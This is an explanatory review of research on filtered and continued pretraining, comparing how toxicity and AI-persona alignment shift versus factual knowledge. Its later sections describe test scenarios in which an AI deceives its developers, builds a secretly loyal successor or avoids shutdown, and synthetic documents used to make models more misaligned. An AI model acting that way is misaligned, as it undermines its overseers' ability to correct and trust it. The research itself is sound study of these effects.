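# Whether continued pretraining on filtered text changes a model's dispositions more readily than it removes its factual knowledge

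## What is filtered continued pretraining, and what is it meant to stand in for?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, several billion numbers that start out random and are set during pretraining. The training software feeds the model ordinary documents, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After some hundreds of billions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or an argument in a comment section but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers train it to do that in post-training, using instructions, conversations and preferences.

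Developers usually train a base model in two stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a more carefully selected mixture. The second stage is called midtraining or, in some papers, annealing. During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and anyone who has a checkpoint can resume training from it, including other researchers. For their baseline, for example, Tice and colleagues used a checkpoint that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had released with *Deep Ignorance*, a filtering study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

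Continued pretraining means resuming next-token training from a checkpoint on more ordinary documents. In filtered continued pretraining, or filtered continuation, a certain kind of content is first removed from those documents, but the checkpoint has already been trained on unfiltered text. Filtered continuation is meant to stand in for filtering from the start, where the unwanted content is removed before the first training step, while the weights are still random.

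### How a filter works

The simplest filters are blocklists. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on heuristics that drop particular web addresses or explicit profanity. O'Brien and colleagues needed a more precise filter because they wanted to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon and keep the rest. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers, producing a blocklist of 6,178 entries. They flagged any document containing two or more of these terms for further inspection. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without being flagged.

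O'Brien and colleagues' strict setting removed every document that their keyword blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The list includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The milder setting therefore adds a classifier, a small model they trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to score each flagged document, and removes only those that score above a threshold.

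A stricter filtering threshold removes more of the unwanted documents but also more of the useful ones. In *DETER* (2026), which filters medical text, the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. The paper uses a stricter threshold, which removes a fifth of all tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens instead of whole documents, and report the same loss of the unwanted capability with less damage to the others.

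Text removed by filtering has to be replaced, since otherwise the filtered model would also have had less training. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI systems, which made up 9.3% of their pretraining data, and replaced it by resampling from the remaining documents.

### What the substitute saves

Training a model costs far more than filtering its data. O'Brien and colleagues put the computation for their most compute-intensive filtering pipeline at 0.83% of the computation for training. But a filter that acts from the start of training requires a new training run each time someone changes it.

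Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for each 6.9B model, which would cost roughly $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. That total includes base training on 550 billion tokens and post-training. O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips, for a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens without post-training.

For their late-stage experiments Tice and colleagues continued from a finished base model for 1 billion tokens. A standard approximation puts the computation for training at

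C = 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. P is the same in both cases, so the ratio of the costs is the ratio of the tokens, 550 to 1. That makes the continuation a matter of 28 to 36 chip-hours, or some $50 to $65. The figure is rough, because the model reads longer passages in the continuation than in most of its pretraining and each token then costs a little more. Even so, someone with the budget for one new model could try several hundred continuations.

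The saving in compute is smaller if the question is about the finished assistant. In Tice and colleagues' study, the supervised part of post-training used about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as the continued pretraining. As Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, each change to the pretraining text requires a full round of post-training before anyone can measure its effect. The usual shortcut is to train the post-trained model directly on the new documents, but they found that this damages the model. After such training on synthetic documents, one model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Continued pretraining that is meant to imitate pretraining should therefore start from a base model.

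Continuation has good precedent as a low-compute test of data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes judging small specialised datasets by annealing a half-trained 8B model on 40 billion tokens. *Zyda-2* (2024) describes the same method with a 2.7B model, and reports a much clearer signal than from training small models from scratch. But these tests measure what a model gains from added text, so they are a weaker precedent for testing the effect of withholding text that the checkpoint has already trained on. In Tice and colleagues' corpus, filtering from the start withholds about 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. A filtered continuation of 1 billion tokens, at the same rate, would withhold about 93 million, and only after the model had trained on the 46.5 billion. To match the effect of filtering from the start, what the model learned from that text would have to fade or be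 overridden, which may well happen for some kinds of content and not for others.

### Removing, selecting and adding text

Researchers use "filtering" loosely, and three different interventions can end up under the word.

Removing the bad text and keeping the rest is filtering in the strict sense, and it is the only one of the three approaches that should be called filtering here. It is also what developers mostly describe. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus.

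Filtering can mean selecting unusually clean or instructive text and training only on that. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) compares continued pretraining on a full Portuguese web corpus with continued pretraining on its educational part. The smaller of its two models reached a benchmark score of 14.1 after 20 billion educational tokens, close to the 14.6 it reached with the full corpus. Among the quality filters in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the loosest keeps half of the original pool and the tightest keeps 2.1%. Text selected that strictly differs from the original pool in tone and subject, so if a model becomes more polite after training on it, the cause may be the instructive text more than the absence of insults.

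Another approach is to add text that shows the wanted behaviour, as Tice and colleagues did in their billion-token continuation. Half of it consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems, and the other half was replay, which is text from earlier in training, mixed in so that the model would forget less. Their run gives a reasonable estimate of the compute needed for a filtered continuation of that length, although it did not use filtering itself.

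Separating the effect of removing documents from the effect of adding new ones requires training separate models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trains them from scratch, one on a corpus with harmful documents removed and others on a corpus that keeps those documents and adds written reflections on selected documents. Continuation experiments do this less often, although it matters more there because the new text is the only thing acting on the weights.

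Tice and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both used DCLM, a web corpus that had already been filtered for quality, so each team's "unfiltered" models are also unfiltered only with respect to one topic.

### Dispositions, facts and procedures

A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could produce several different outputs. Suppose two models can each write either a polite or a rude reply to a customer whose soup was cold. If only one of them nearly always writes the polite reply, the models differ in disposition and perhaps in nothing else. Tone, toxicity and persona are dispositions, as is a tendency to choose aligned or misaligned actions.

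Factual knowledge is specific content that a model can state correctly when asked, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out a task in several steps. Mending a puncture, for example, means finding the hole, roughening the rubber, spreading the glue, waiting until it is tacky and pressing on the patch. A model might answer every question about rubber and glue correctly and still give instructions that apply the patch too early. A test of single facts therefore may not reliably measure procedural knowledge, including knowledge of hazardous procedures.

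Some behaviour depends on both disposition and knowledge. Suppose a model declines to explain how to open a neighbour's lock. It must tend to decline such requests, but it must also know enough about locks and burglary to recognise this as one of them. If it loses that knowledge, it may start to comply, but with useless instructions. A change in refusal rate after filtering could therefore come from a change in disposition or in knowledge, so refusal rate should not count as a pure measure of disposition.

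O'Brien and colleagues make much the same distinction. To explain why filtering worked better in their study than in earlier work on toxic text, they speculate that propensities such as toxicity don't require precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of the documents. They were considering only models trained on filtered data from the start, so it is unclear whether the distinction also predicts what continued pretraining can change.

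### Making "more readily" measurable

Tests of dispositions and tests of knowledge use different scales. Tice and colleagues measure how often a model picks the misaligned of two actions, over 4,174 short scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues measure accuracy on biology questions with four possible answers. A model that guesses at random gets 50% on the first test and 25% on the second, so a two-point drop on one is not equivalent to a two-point drop on the other.

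One remedy is to ask how far a continuation gets towards the result it is supposed to imitate:

share of the gap closed = (unfiltered score − continued score) ÷ (unfiltered score − filtered-from-the-start score).

This reference created the measure to compare results reported on different scales. A value of 0 means that continued pretraining on filtered text did not change the score, and a value of 1 means that it changed the score as much as filtering from the start did. A negative value means that the score moved in the wrong direction. A value above 1 means that the score changed more than it did with filtering from the start, which would suggest that something besides the removal of text contributed.

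On one set of scenarios, Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and their filtered model 31%. If continued pretraining on filtered text lowered the unfiltered model's rate to 38% (an invented figure), it would close half the gap. On O'Brien and colleagues' harder biology questions, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the filtered model about 35%. A two-point drop would close a quarter of that gap, but only a seventh of the gap on the scenarios.

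Nutter and colleagues have already reported a ratio of this sort, finding that their method avoided 61% of the damage the usual shortcut did to the consistency of one large model's preferences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tracks a gap in the opposite direction, reporting that further training on a mixture of data closed part of a filtered protein model's deficit on viral proteins.

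The measure's main weakness is its denominator, which requires a model that was filtered from the start. Without one, we can report only a change in points, not a share of the gap. Even with one, noise swamps the ratio if the gap is small. Tice and colleagues' two rates have standard errors of about two points and one point across different wordings of the prompts, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the training runs. Filters also leak, and *DETER* warns that even a few documents that slip through can quickly improve a model's predictions in the forbidden subject. Continued pretraining that closed the whole gap would therefore only match a model trained with a leaky filter, which would still have some knowledge of the subject.

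Any further training changes a model somewhat, so the unfiltered score in the formula should come from a control model that has also been trained further. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a control that continues on its ordinary web text for the same number of tokens. The control for a filtered continuation should likewise continue on the same documents with the bad ones left in.

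This report examines the claim that filtered continued pretraining closes a larger share of the gap for dispositions than for factual knowledge when both are measured from the same checkpoint and over the same number of tokens.

The claim that dispositions change more readily would be weakened if the model lost as large a share of its factual knowledge as it changed of its dispositions, or a larger one. To support the claim, a model must do more than keep its facts after continued pretraining. Its dispositions must also change, and by more than those of the matching model trained on unfiltered text. If they change only when the new text is specially selected or written, the result is about that text rather than filtering.

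The most awkward possibility is that the apparent difference between dispositions and knowledge comes from how researchers test them. A model's default behaviour is what it does under ordinary prompts, while its elicited behaviour is what it does under prompts or further training chosen to draw that behaviour out. Researchers could easily measure tone by default behaviour and hazardous knowledge by elicited behaviour. If the old tone came back as soon as someone tried to elicit it, continued pretraining would have hidden both the disposition and the facts.

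## How far does toxicity fall when training continues on clean text?

Most experiments on this question follow a design from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. They measured how often a language model writes something rude or hateful without being asked to, and tested whether more training on clean text would stop it. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, and continued its pretraining for three passes over 151,915 web documents with very low toxicity scores.

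### How the experiments measure toxicity

The scores came from Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its developers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, with 0.5 as the threshold.

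Gehman and colleagues drew 100,000 sentences from web pages, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half to make a prompt. The model received the first half and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The researchers then computed two numbers. The average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reached the threshold. If 24 continuations of a sentence about gardening score below 0.1 and the last scores 0.8, the maximum for that prompt is 0.8, and the prompt counts as having produced toxic text.

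Both numbers therefore describe a model's worst output in 25 attempts, which is much more toxic than its typical output. Unprompted samples all come from the same distribution, so we can calculate the toxicity rate for a single sample. If p is the chance that one sample is toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)^25. GPT-2's unprompted toxicity probability of 33% corresponds to a p of about 1.6%.

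The Perspective classifier is noisy on single texts but does much better on averages. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 passages written by GPT-2 and agreed with the classifier 80% of the time. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022), 187 people rated continuations from 19 models, and the models' average human ratings correlated with their average Perspective scores at 0.97. The average scores are therefore a fair guide to which of two models is more toxic.

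### What happened to GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues also trained a second copy of GPT-2 on an equally large set of the most toxic documents. The table gives the average maximum toxicity, then the toxicity probability.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 0.44; 33% | 0.51; 48% | 0.75; 88% |
| Continued on least toxic text | 0.30; 9% | 0.37; 23% | 0.57; 59% |
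| Continued on most toxic text | 0.80; 93% | 0.69; 77% | 0.85; 96% |

Continued training on clean text cut the toxicity rate for a single unprompted sample from 1.6% to about 0.4%, by the conversion above. The effect was smaller with prompts, especially toxic ones. The toxicity probability fell by almost three quarters without a prompt, by half with non-toxic prompts and by a third with toxic prompts. On 327 prompts, every model and every detoxification method in the study produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can fully forget toxic training text, and suspected that the text may stay latent in the weights.

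The study has no control trained further on ordinary text alone. The closest comparison is a copy of GPT-2 trained further on a random sample of documents, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, and then given the non-toxic label before each prompt. Its toxicity probability with non-toxic prompts was 44%, compared with 48% for GPT-2 as released and 23% for the copy trained on clean text. The drop to 23% therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of documents, and hardly at all from the extra training.

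Training on clean text seemed to make the model only slightly worse at predicting text. Gehman and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Perplexity on held-out web text rose from 18.04 to 18.57. It rose to 18.53 in the copy trained on toxic text, so the small increase probably came from training on a narrow slice of the web, whether toxic or clean.

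### The clean text was selected, which is more than filtered

The clean text in these experiments is the least toxic 2% of documents in a web corpus, which is a much stricter selection than filtering out toxic documents. Gehman and colleagues estimate that only 2.1% of the documents in that corpus score above the 0.5 toxicity threshold, so a filter that removed them would have kept nearly everything.

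Keeping only the least toxic documents makes the training text much cleaner than removing only the most toxic ones. In the sample of the same corpus in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022), the average document scored 15.7% for toxicity, the least toxic 2% averaged 1.4%, and the most toxic 5% averaged 55.9%. Removing that 5% would lower the average only to about 13.6%, and a model that continued training on the rest would read almost the same text as before.

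Park and Rudzicz trained one copy of GPT-2 on the cleanest 2% and another on the cleanest 5%. They tested both on 1,225 prompts that had drawn toxic text from every unmodified model in Gehman and colleagues' study. GPT-2 as released gave toxic continuations to 38.9% of these prompts, compared with 16.5% after training on the cleanest 2% and 11.2% after training on the cleanest 5%. The larger set worked better despite being slightly less clean, so below a certain level of toxicity, the amount of text seems to matter more than how clean it is. They also trained two copies on the most toxic 5% and 2%, but used them only to steer other models and did not report the copies' own toxicity rates.

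The experiment in this group that came closest to strict filtering did not reduce toxicity. Wang and colleagues took a public set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, removed the toxic ones, and continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its toxicity probability rose from 59% to 61%. They suspect that the comments labelled non-toxic were still, on average, much more toxic than their other training text. The comments were also a new source for the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

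### Larger models and text that the model wrote itself

GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so a result from it might not carry over to larger models. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models with between 126 million and 530 billion weights, all trained on the same corpus. Before any intervention, the models' toxicity probabilities were all between 57% and 59%, which suggests that toxicity depends on the training text and very little on model size.

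Toxicity was harder to reduce in larger models. After continued training on the cleanest 2% of web text, it fell from 57% to 37% in the smallest model, by 14 to 16 points in the three middle sizes, and only from 59% to 49% in the 530B model. The largest model also got worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising by 17%, compared with about 1% in the smallest. Wang and colleagues conclude that large models need more data or more training for their toxicity to fall as far.

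Wang and colleagues also trained each model on documents it had generated itself, partly from prompts that had already led to harmless text. The team kept only the less toxic half. This set was a third of the size of the web set but worked better at every scale. Toxicity fell to 30% in the smallest model and 43% in the largest. Wang and colleagues suggest that such text covers what the model is most likely to write, so training on it changes that output in particular. That is plausible, but filtering the web could not produce the same documents, so the result is about the effect of adding text.

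Accuracy fell moderately. Over nine tasks, the 530B model averaged 64.6% at the start, 63.4% after training on clean web text, and 62.6% after training on text it had generated. Five passes through the self-generated text instead of three lowered the toxicity probability from 43% to 39%, but also lowered accuracy to 58.8%. Most of the drop in toxicity came early, with little increase in perplexity, and further training had less and less effect. This fits the idea that dispositions change before factual knowledge is lost.

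But the nine tasks are a poor measure of factual knowledge. They include everyday reasoning, judgements about word meaning, and reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model is given. None of them requires the model to recall a date or a name from memory, so it could lose facts without becoming less accurate on these tasks.

Instead of changing all the weights, Wang and colleagues inserted small new layers, called adapters, and trained only those. The 530B model with adapters reached a toxicity probability of 41% on its own text, slightly lower than with full training, and kept an accuracy of 63.3%. Because the original weights had not changed, they still contained whatever the model had learned from toxic text, and the new layers only made it less likely to appear in the output.

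### Does the model lose knowledge along with its toxicity?

Two more recent papers report toxicity alongside accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that comes closer to testing factual knowledge. Both use text made for the purpose, so they too are experiments on added text.

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech. They then generated documents with the original GPT-2 XL, favouring tokens to which the hateful copy assigned low probability, and trained other models on these documents. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a newer model to rewrite a hate-speech dataset into inoffensive sentences with the same general meaning, and trained on the result. Both teams prompted the models with statements about social groups and counted, as before, how often at least one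 of 25 continuations was toxic. They used a different classifier, Detoxify, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from Perspective.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%, and only the points above 25% reflect knowledge.

| Experiment | Toxicity probability | MMLU accuracy | Loss of margin over guessing |
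|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, OPT-6.7B | 78% → 28% | 34.4% → 30.2% | 45% |
| Lu and colleagues, Falcon-7B | 60% → 33% | 39.3% → 34.0% | 37% |
| Lu and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 58% → 29% | 41.7% → 36.3% | 33% |
| Shao and colleagues, OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 34.1% → 32.8% | 14% |
| Shao and colleagues, Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 39.3% → 35.1% | 29% |
| Shao and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 40.9% → 38.6% | 14% |

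Lu and colleagues describe the accuracy of their detoxified GPT-2 XL as comparable to the original's, and Shao and colleagues call the effect on downstream performance negligible. A drop of four or five points is small on a scale of 100, but much larger as a share of the accuracy above what guessing would achieve. In Lu and colleagues' runs at the higher of their two learning rates, the larger models lost between a third and nearly half of their above-chance accuracy, while their toxicity fell by between 45% and 64%. On these figures alone, it would be hard to say that the models' disposition changed while their knowledge stayed intact.

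As a control, Lu and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary GPT-2 XL text, generated without the hateful copy. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy fell to 37.8%, nearly as far as with the detoxifying text, but its toxicity probability barely moved, from 58% to 57%. Falcon-7B lost almost five points of accuracy, though its toxicity also fell, to 46%. Most of the accuracy loss in these two models therefore seems to come from training on a weaker model's prose rather than from making them less toxic. OPT-6.7B lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary text. It also lost almost none on the detoxifying text at the lower learning rate, but its toxicity fell only to 55%. For that model, a larger drop in toxicity did come with a larger loss of accuracy.

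A model may score worse on MMLU because it has become worse at handling the question format, while the facts are still retrievable in some other way. These experiments can therefore show a loss of measured knowledge, but not that any particular fact is gone.

Shao and colleagues' models kept more of their accuracy and became less toxic, but their writing suffered. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's continuations, measured with the original LLaMA2-7B, rose from 7.5 before training to 18.4 afterwards, and the share of distinct three-word sequences in them fell by half. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs may have become more conservative or template-like. A model that repeats a few bland phrases will score low for toxicity, but this is less useful than learning to discuss the same subjects civilly.

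The cleaning method also affected how far toxicity fell. When Shao and colleagues only prompted a model to rewrite the hate speech politely, training GPT-2 XL on the result lowered its toxicity probability from 54% to 48%. When they also suppressed the tokens favoured by a model trained on hate speech, the probability fell to 26%. Accuracy on MMLU was about 31% in both cases.

### What perplexity can say about facts

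Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, report a trade-off between safety and preserving knowledge. They fine-tuned four multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured toxicity in seven. For Aya Expanse 8B, training on Spanish lowered the average toxicity score across languages by 10.4 points, from 23.1. Training on Hindi raised it by 9.6 points and training on Chinese raised it by 8.2, so a small set of neutral sentences can also make a model more toxic. Beniwal and colleagues think shared scripts and each language's share of the original pretraining text explain much of the variation.

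Their evidence on knowledge is perplexity, which worsened overall when they trained on small subsets of the sentences or on all languages at once. Perplexity averages over every token in a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Very few tokens in ordinary prose carry a fact that the model has to remember. Suppose one token in a hundred does, and that the model forgets all of these facts, so that its probability for each such token drops from 50% to 1%. The average rises by ln(50)/100, or about 0.039, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.4. Now suppose instead that the model forgets nothing but has moved to a slightly different style, and gives every token a probability 4% lower than before. Perplexity again becomes 10.4.

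Perplexity can rise with or without catastrophic forgetting of facts. Beniwal and colleagues have shown that their models predict text less well, which is a real drawback, but not that the models lost knowledge. Similarly, the perplexity of Gehman and colleagues' clean copy of GPT-2 rose by only 3%, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the model kept its factual knowledge.

### Harm to harmless text and to minority dialects

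Training on clean documents also made the model worse at predicting non-toxic text. On the non-toxic part of Gehman and colleagues' test set, perplexity rose from 20.25 to 20.79, about the same increase as on the whole set.

Toxicity may fall unevenly. Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to text that resembles African American English, and Gehman and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 for their prompts and 0.21 for the natural continuations. Such classifiers also overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Training text selected by these scores will probably include less writing by Black authors, and Gehman and colleagues warn that the model may then do worse on such writing. Park and Rudzicz regard Perspective as unbiased across identity groups because its accuracy stayed high when its developers swapped one identity term for another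 in test sentences. But that test only changes which group a sentence mentions, so a classifier could pass it and still misjudge text written in a dialect.

The measured damage is modest so far. Wang and colleagues compared a model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about people from four ethnic groups, before and after training on cleaned text it had generated. Perplexity rose by 1.2 for Europeans, 1.3 for Asians and Africans, and 1.6 for Hispanics. Sentences about Hispanics already had the highest perplexity, and the proportional increases were similar across groups, at about 9% to 10%. However, the test used encyclopaedia sentences, so it doesn't measure the effect on people who write to the model in a dialect. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detoxification amplified bias against minority groups.

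### Filtering toxic text from the start

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights from scratch to compare ways of preparing a corpus. For some models, they removed every document above a given Perspective toxicity score, with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. These models produced less toxic text but also generalised less well to other tasks.

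Removing the toxic part of a corpus before training begins lowers toxicity. The continuation experiments changed toxicity with much cleaner, selected or purpose-written text, and the one closest to plain removal found no improvement. The two kinds of experiment also used different models, corpora and training lengths, so we can't calculate the share of the toxicity gap closed from these results.

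Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality documents improved models' performance on their tasks but also made the models substantially more toxic. One reason may be that books score high on quality and contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. In the corpora they studied, highly toxic documents had better text quality than documents of low toxicity. Continued training on "high-quality" text may therefore not make a model less toxic.

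A less toxic base model may not always make a safer assistant. Post-training has to teach the assistant to recognise abuse, for example when a user asks for help with an insulting message to a colleague, but a toxicity filter removes much of the text from which a model could learn what abuse looks like. Longpre and colleagues found targeted benefits from the opposite filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

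Park and Rudzicz's work with toxic copies of GPT-2 shows how knowledge of toxic text can help reduce toxicity. They ran a copy trained on abuse alongside the model they wanted to improve, and lowered the probability of any token that the toxic copy favoured more strongly. This reduced toxic continuations on the hard prompts from 38.9% to 29.5% for GPT-2 as released, and from 16.5% to 8.8% for the copy trained on the cleanest 2% of documents. The toxic copy supplied information that clean text had not. But that information was in a second model, and neither team turned its models into assistants, so it is still an inference that a single assistant would benefit in the same way from having read toxic text before post-training.

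## Do persona and alignment tendencies move in the same way?

Clean text made models less toxic when researchers had selected or written it for that purpose, but the one experiment that came close to simply removing text did not reduce toxicity. The evidence on alignment looks similar. A short period of continued pretraining can greatly change how a model behaves when it plays an AI system, but in every case where it did, researchers had added documents. Most of this evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who tested whether training on text about dangerous AI systems makes a language model more likely to behave like one.

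### How the study measured misalignment

Tice and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write two-choice scenarios based on published work about AI safety, with 2,671 drawn from articles, blog posts and podcast transcripts and 1,503 from a textbook. In one, an AI system has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the system's own values while only appearing to follow the specification. The misaligned option in every scenario brings an advantage that would serve almost any goal, such as more resources or less risk of shutdown.

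Each prompt to a base model starts by stating that the model is an AI. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so each score is an average over eight prompts: four wordings, each with the options in both orders. To check the questions, the team also put them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would. A strong model can therefore identify the misaligned option. In a weak model, the test measures which option the model predicts an AI system would choose, and can't show how the model would act over a long task with real tools.

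The blocklist drops any document that contains certain names or terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that pairs a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The team designed it to catch all 230 examples of machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people in a labelled test set, and accepted that it would also remove much harmless text. For example, it flagged a news report about a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking. The filtered model therefore saw little text about AI of any kind, so its results don't isolate the effect of hostile portrayals.

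Tice and colleagues created the added text by having several language models write thousands of documents for each article scenario, in forms such as news reports, research papers and film summaries. In one set, an AI system in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and in the other it takes the misaligned action. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The textbook scenarios have no accompanying documents, so they test whether an effect generalises. The two sets of questions are still fairly similar, though, because the same model wrote both in the same format and about similar risks.

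### Adding documents did far more than removing them

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models answered without a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

| Training text | Base model: articles | Base model: textbook | Post-trained: articles | Post-trained: textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
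| Filtered from the start | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned documents in continuation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned documents in continuation | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

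Filtering from the start lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Ignorance alone would not produce this result, because a model with no idea how AI systems behave would choose at random and score 50%, and filtering moved the rate further from 50%.

A preference for the first option could also distort the comparison, because it pulls the average towards 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest such preference. The distortion is probably small. If the unfiltered model picked the first option 60% of the time, the top of the range for most of the prompts, about a fifth of its answers would depend on position alone. Leaving those out would lower its average only from 44.7% to about 43%.

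When aligned documents made up about 1% of the tokens throughout training, the rate fell to 9% and 6%, even though that model also trained on all the natural discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples matters more than removing bad ones. Misaligned documents had a much weaker effect when spread throughout training, raising the rate by 6 points on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook questions.

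### A billion tokens at the end

The late experiments used 500 million tokens of synthetic documents. For some models, the team spread them over the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For others, it added them after midtraining, mixed with 500 million tokens of replay. This continuation took only about 240 weight updates, at about 4.2 million tokens each, and lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 0.9%. The model that had aligned documents throughout its training was trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens but chose the misaligned action ten times as often.

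Extra training alone can't account for this, because the continuation with misaligned documents had the same length, learning rate and amount of replay, yet it raised the rate to 73.5%. The difference between 0.9% and 73.5% must come almost entirely from how the AI systems in the documents behaved. But there was no continuation on replay alone, so we don't know how far the rate would have moved without synthetic text.

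It is also unclear why the continuation had a larger effect than midtraining with the same amount of synthetic text. In the continuation, the documents came later and made up half of the training text instead of a hundredth, so recency and concentration changed together. In the midtraining runs, the rates mostly settled early in the stage, which suggests that the effect may require fewer than 500 million tokens.

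By the measure of the share of the gap closed, the continuation with aligned documents scores 3.2 on the article questions:

(44.7 − 0.9) ÷ (44.7 − 30.9) ≈ 3.2.

On the textbook questions it scores 2.2. Both results go well past anything that a perfect imitation of filtering could achieve.

### No late run only removes text

Tice and colleagues did not test what happens when the unfiltered model continues training only on text without AI discourse. All of the late runs in their study add synthetic documents, whether they start from the unfiltered model or the filtered one, so the figure of 3.2 does not estimate the effect of filtered continuation alone.

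When a model also trained on aligned documents, the effect of filtering depended on when the model saw them. With documents throughout training, filtering lowered the base model's misaligned choices on the article questions from 9.2% to 4.2%, and with documents in midtraining, from 6.0% to 2.3%. With documents in the continuation, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 2.8% compared with 0.9%. After post-training, the filtered version of this last pair did better without a system prompt (11.9% compared with 15.2%) but worse when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant (12.4% compared with 9.4%).

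The team judges that such small gains don't justify the trouble of filtering a large corpus. That is reasonable advice for a developer who can write aligned documents. But we can't learn much from these gains about removal alone, because filtering can barely improve a model that already chooses the misaligned action only 1% of the time.

The missing experiment would take little compute. It needs one continuation on midtraining text with the AI documents removed and one on the same text with them left in. The blocklist flagged 7.88% of the midtraining data, so if each run used a billion tokens, the two would differ by about 79 million. The filtered text would contain very little about how AI systems behave, so little of it would contradict what the model had already learned. Training on it seems unlikely to produce a change anywhere near the 44 points that aligned documents produced.

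### What remained after post-training

On the article questions, asked without a system prompt, post-training narrowed the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models from 14 points to 4. The difference after post-training was nearly 10 points when a system prompt told the models they were AI assistants, so the lasting effect of filtering depends a good deal on the system prompt.

The effect of aligned documents lasted better. The model that had them throughout training rose from 9.2% to 13.2%, and the one that had them in the continuation rose from 0.9% to 15.2%. When asked to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, both scored about 9%. The continuation lost more of its effect, but it is clearly the better choice for a developer with a finished base model. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases in both models to their post-training data, whose safety examples deal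 with misuse, such as requests for toxic text, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

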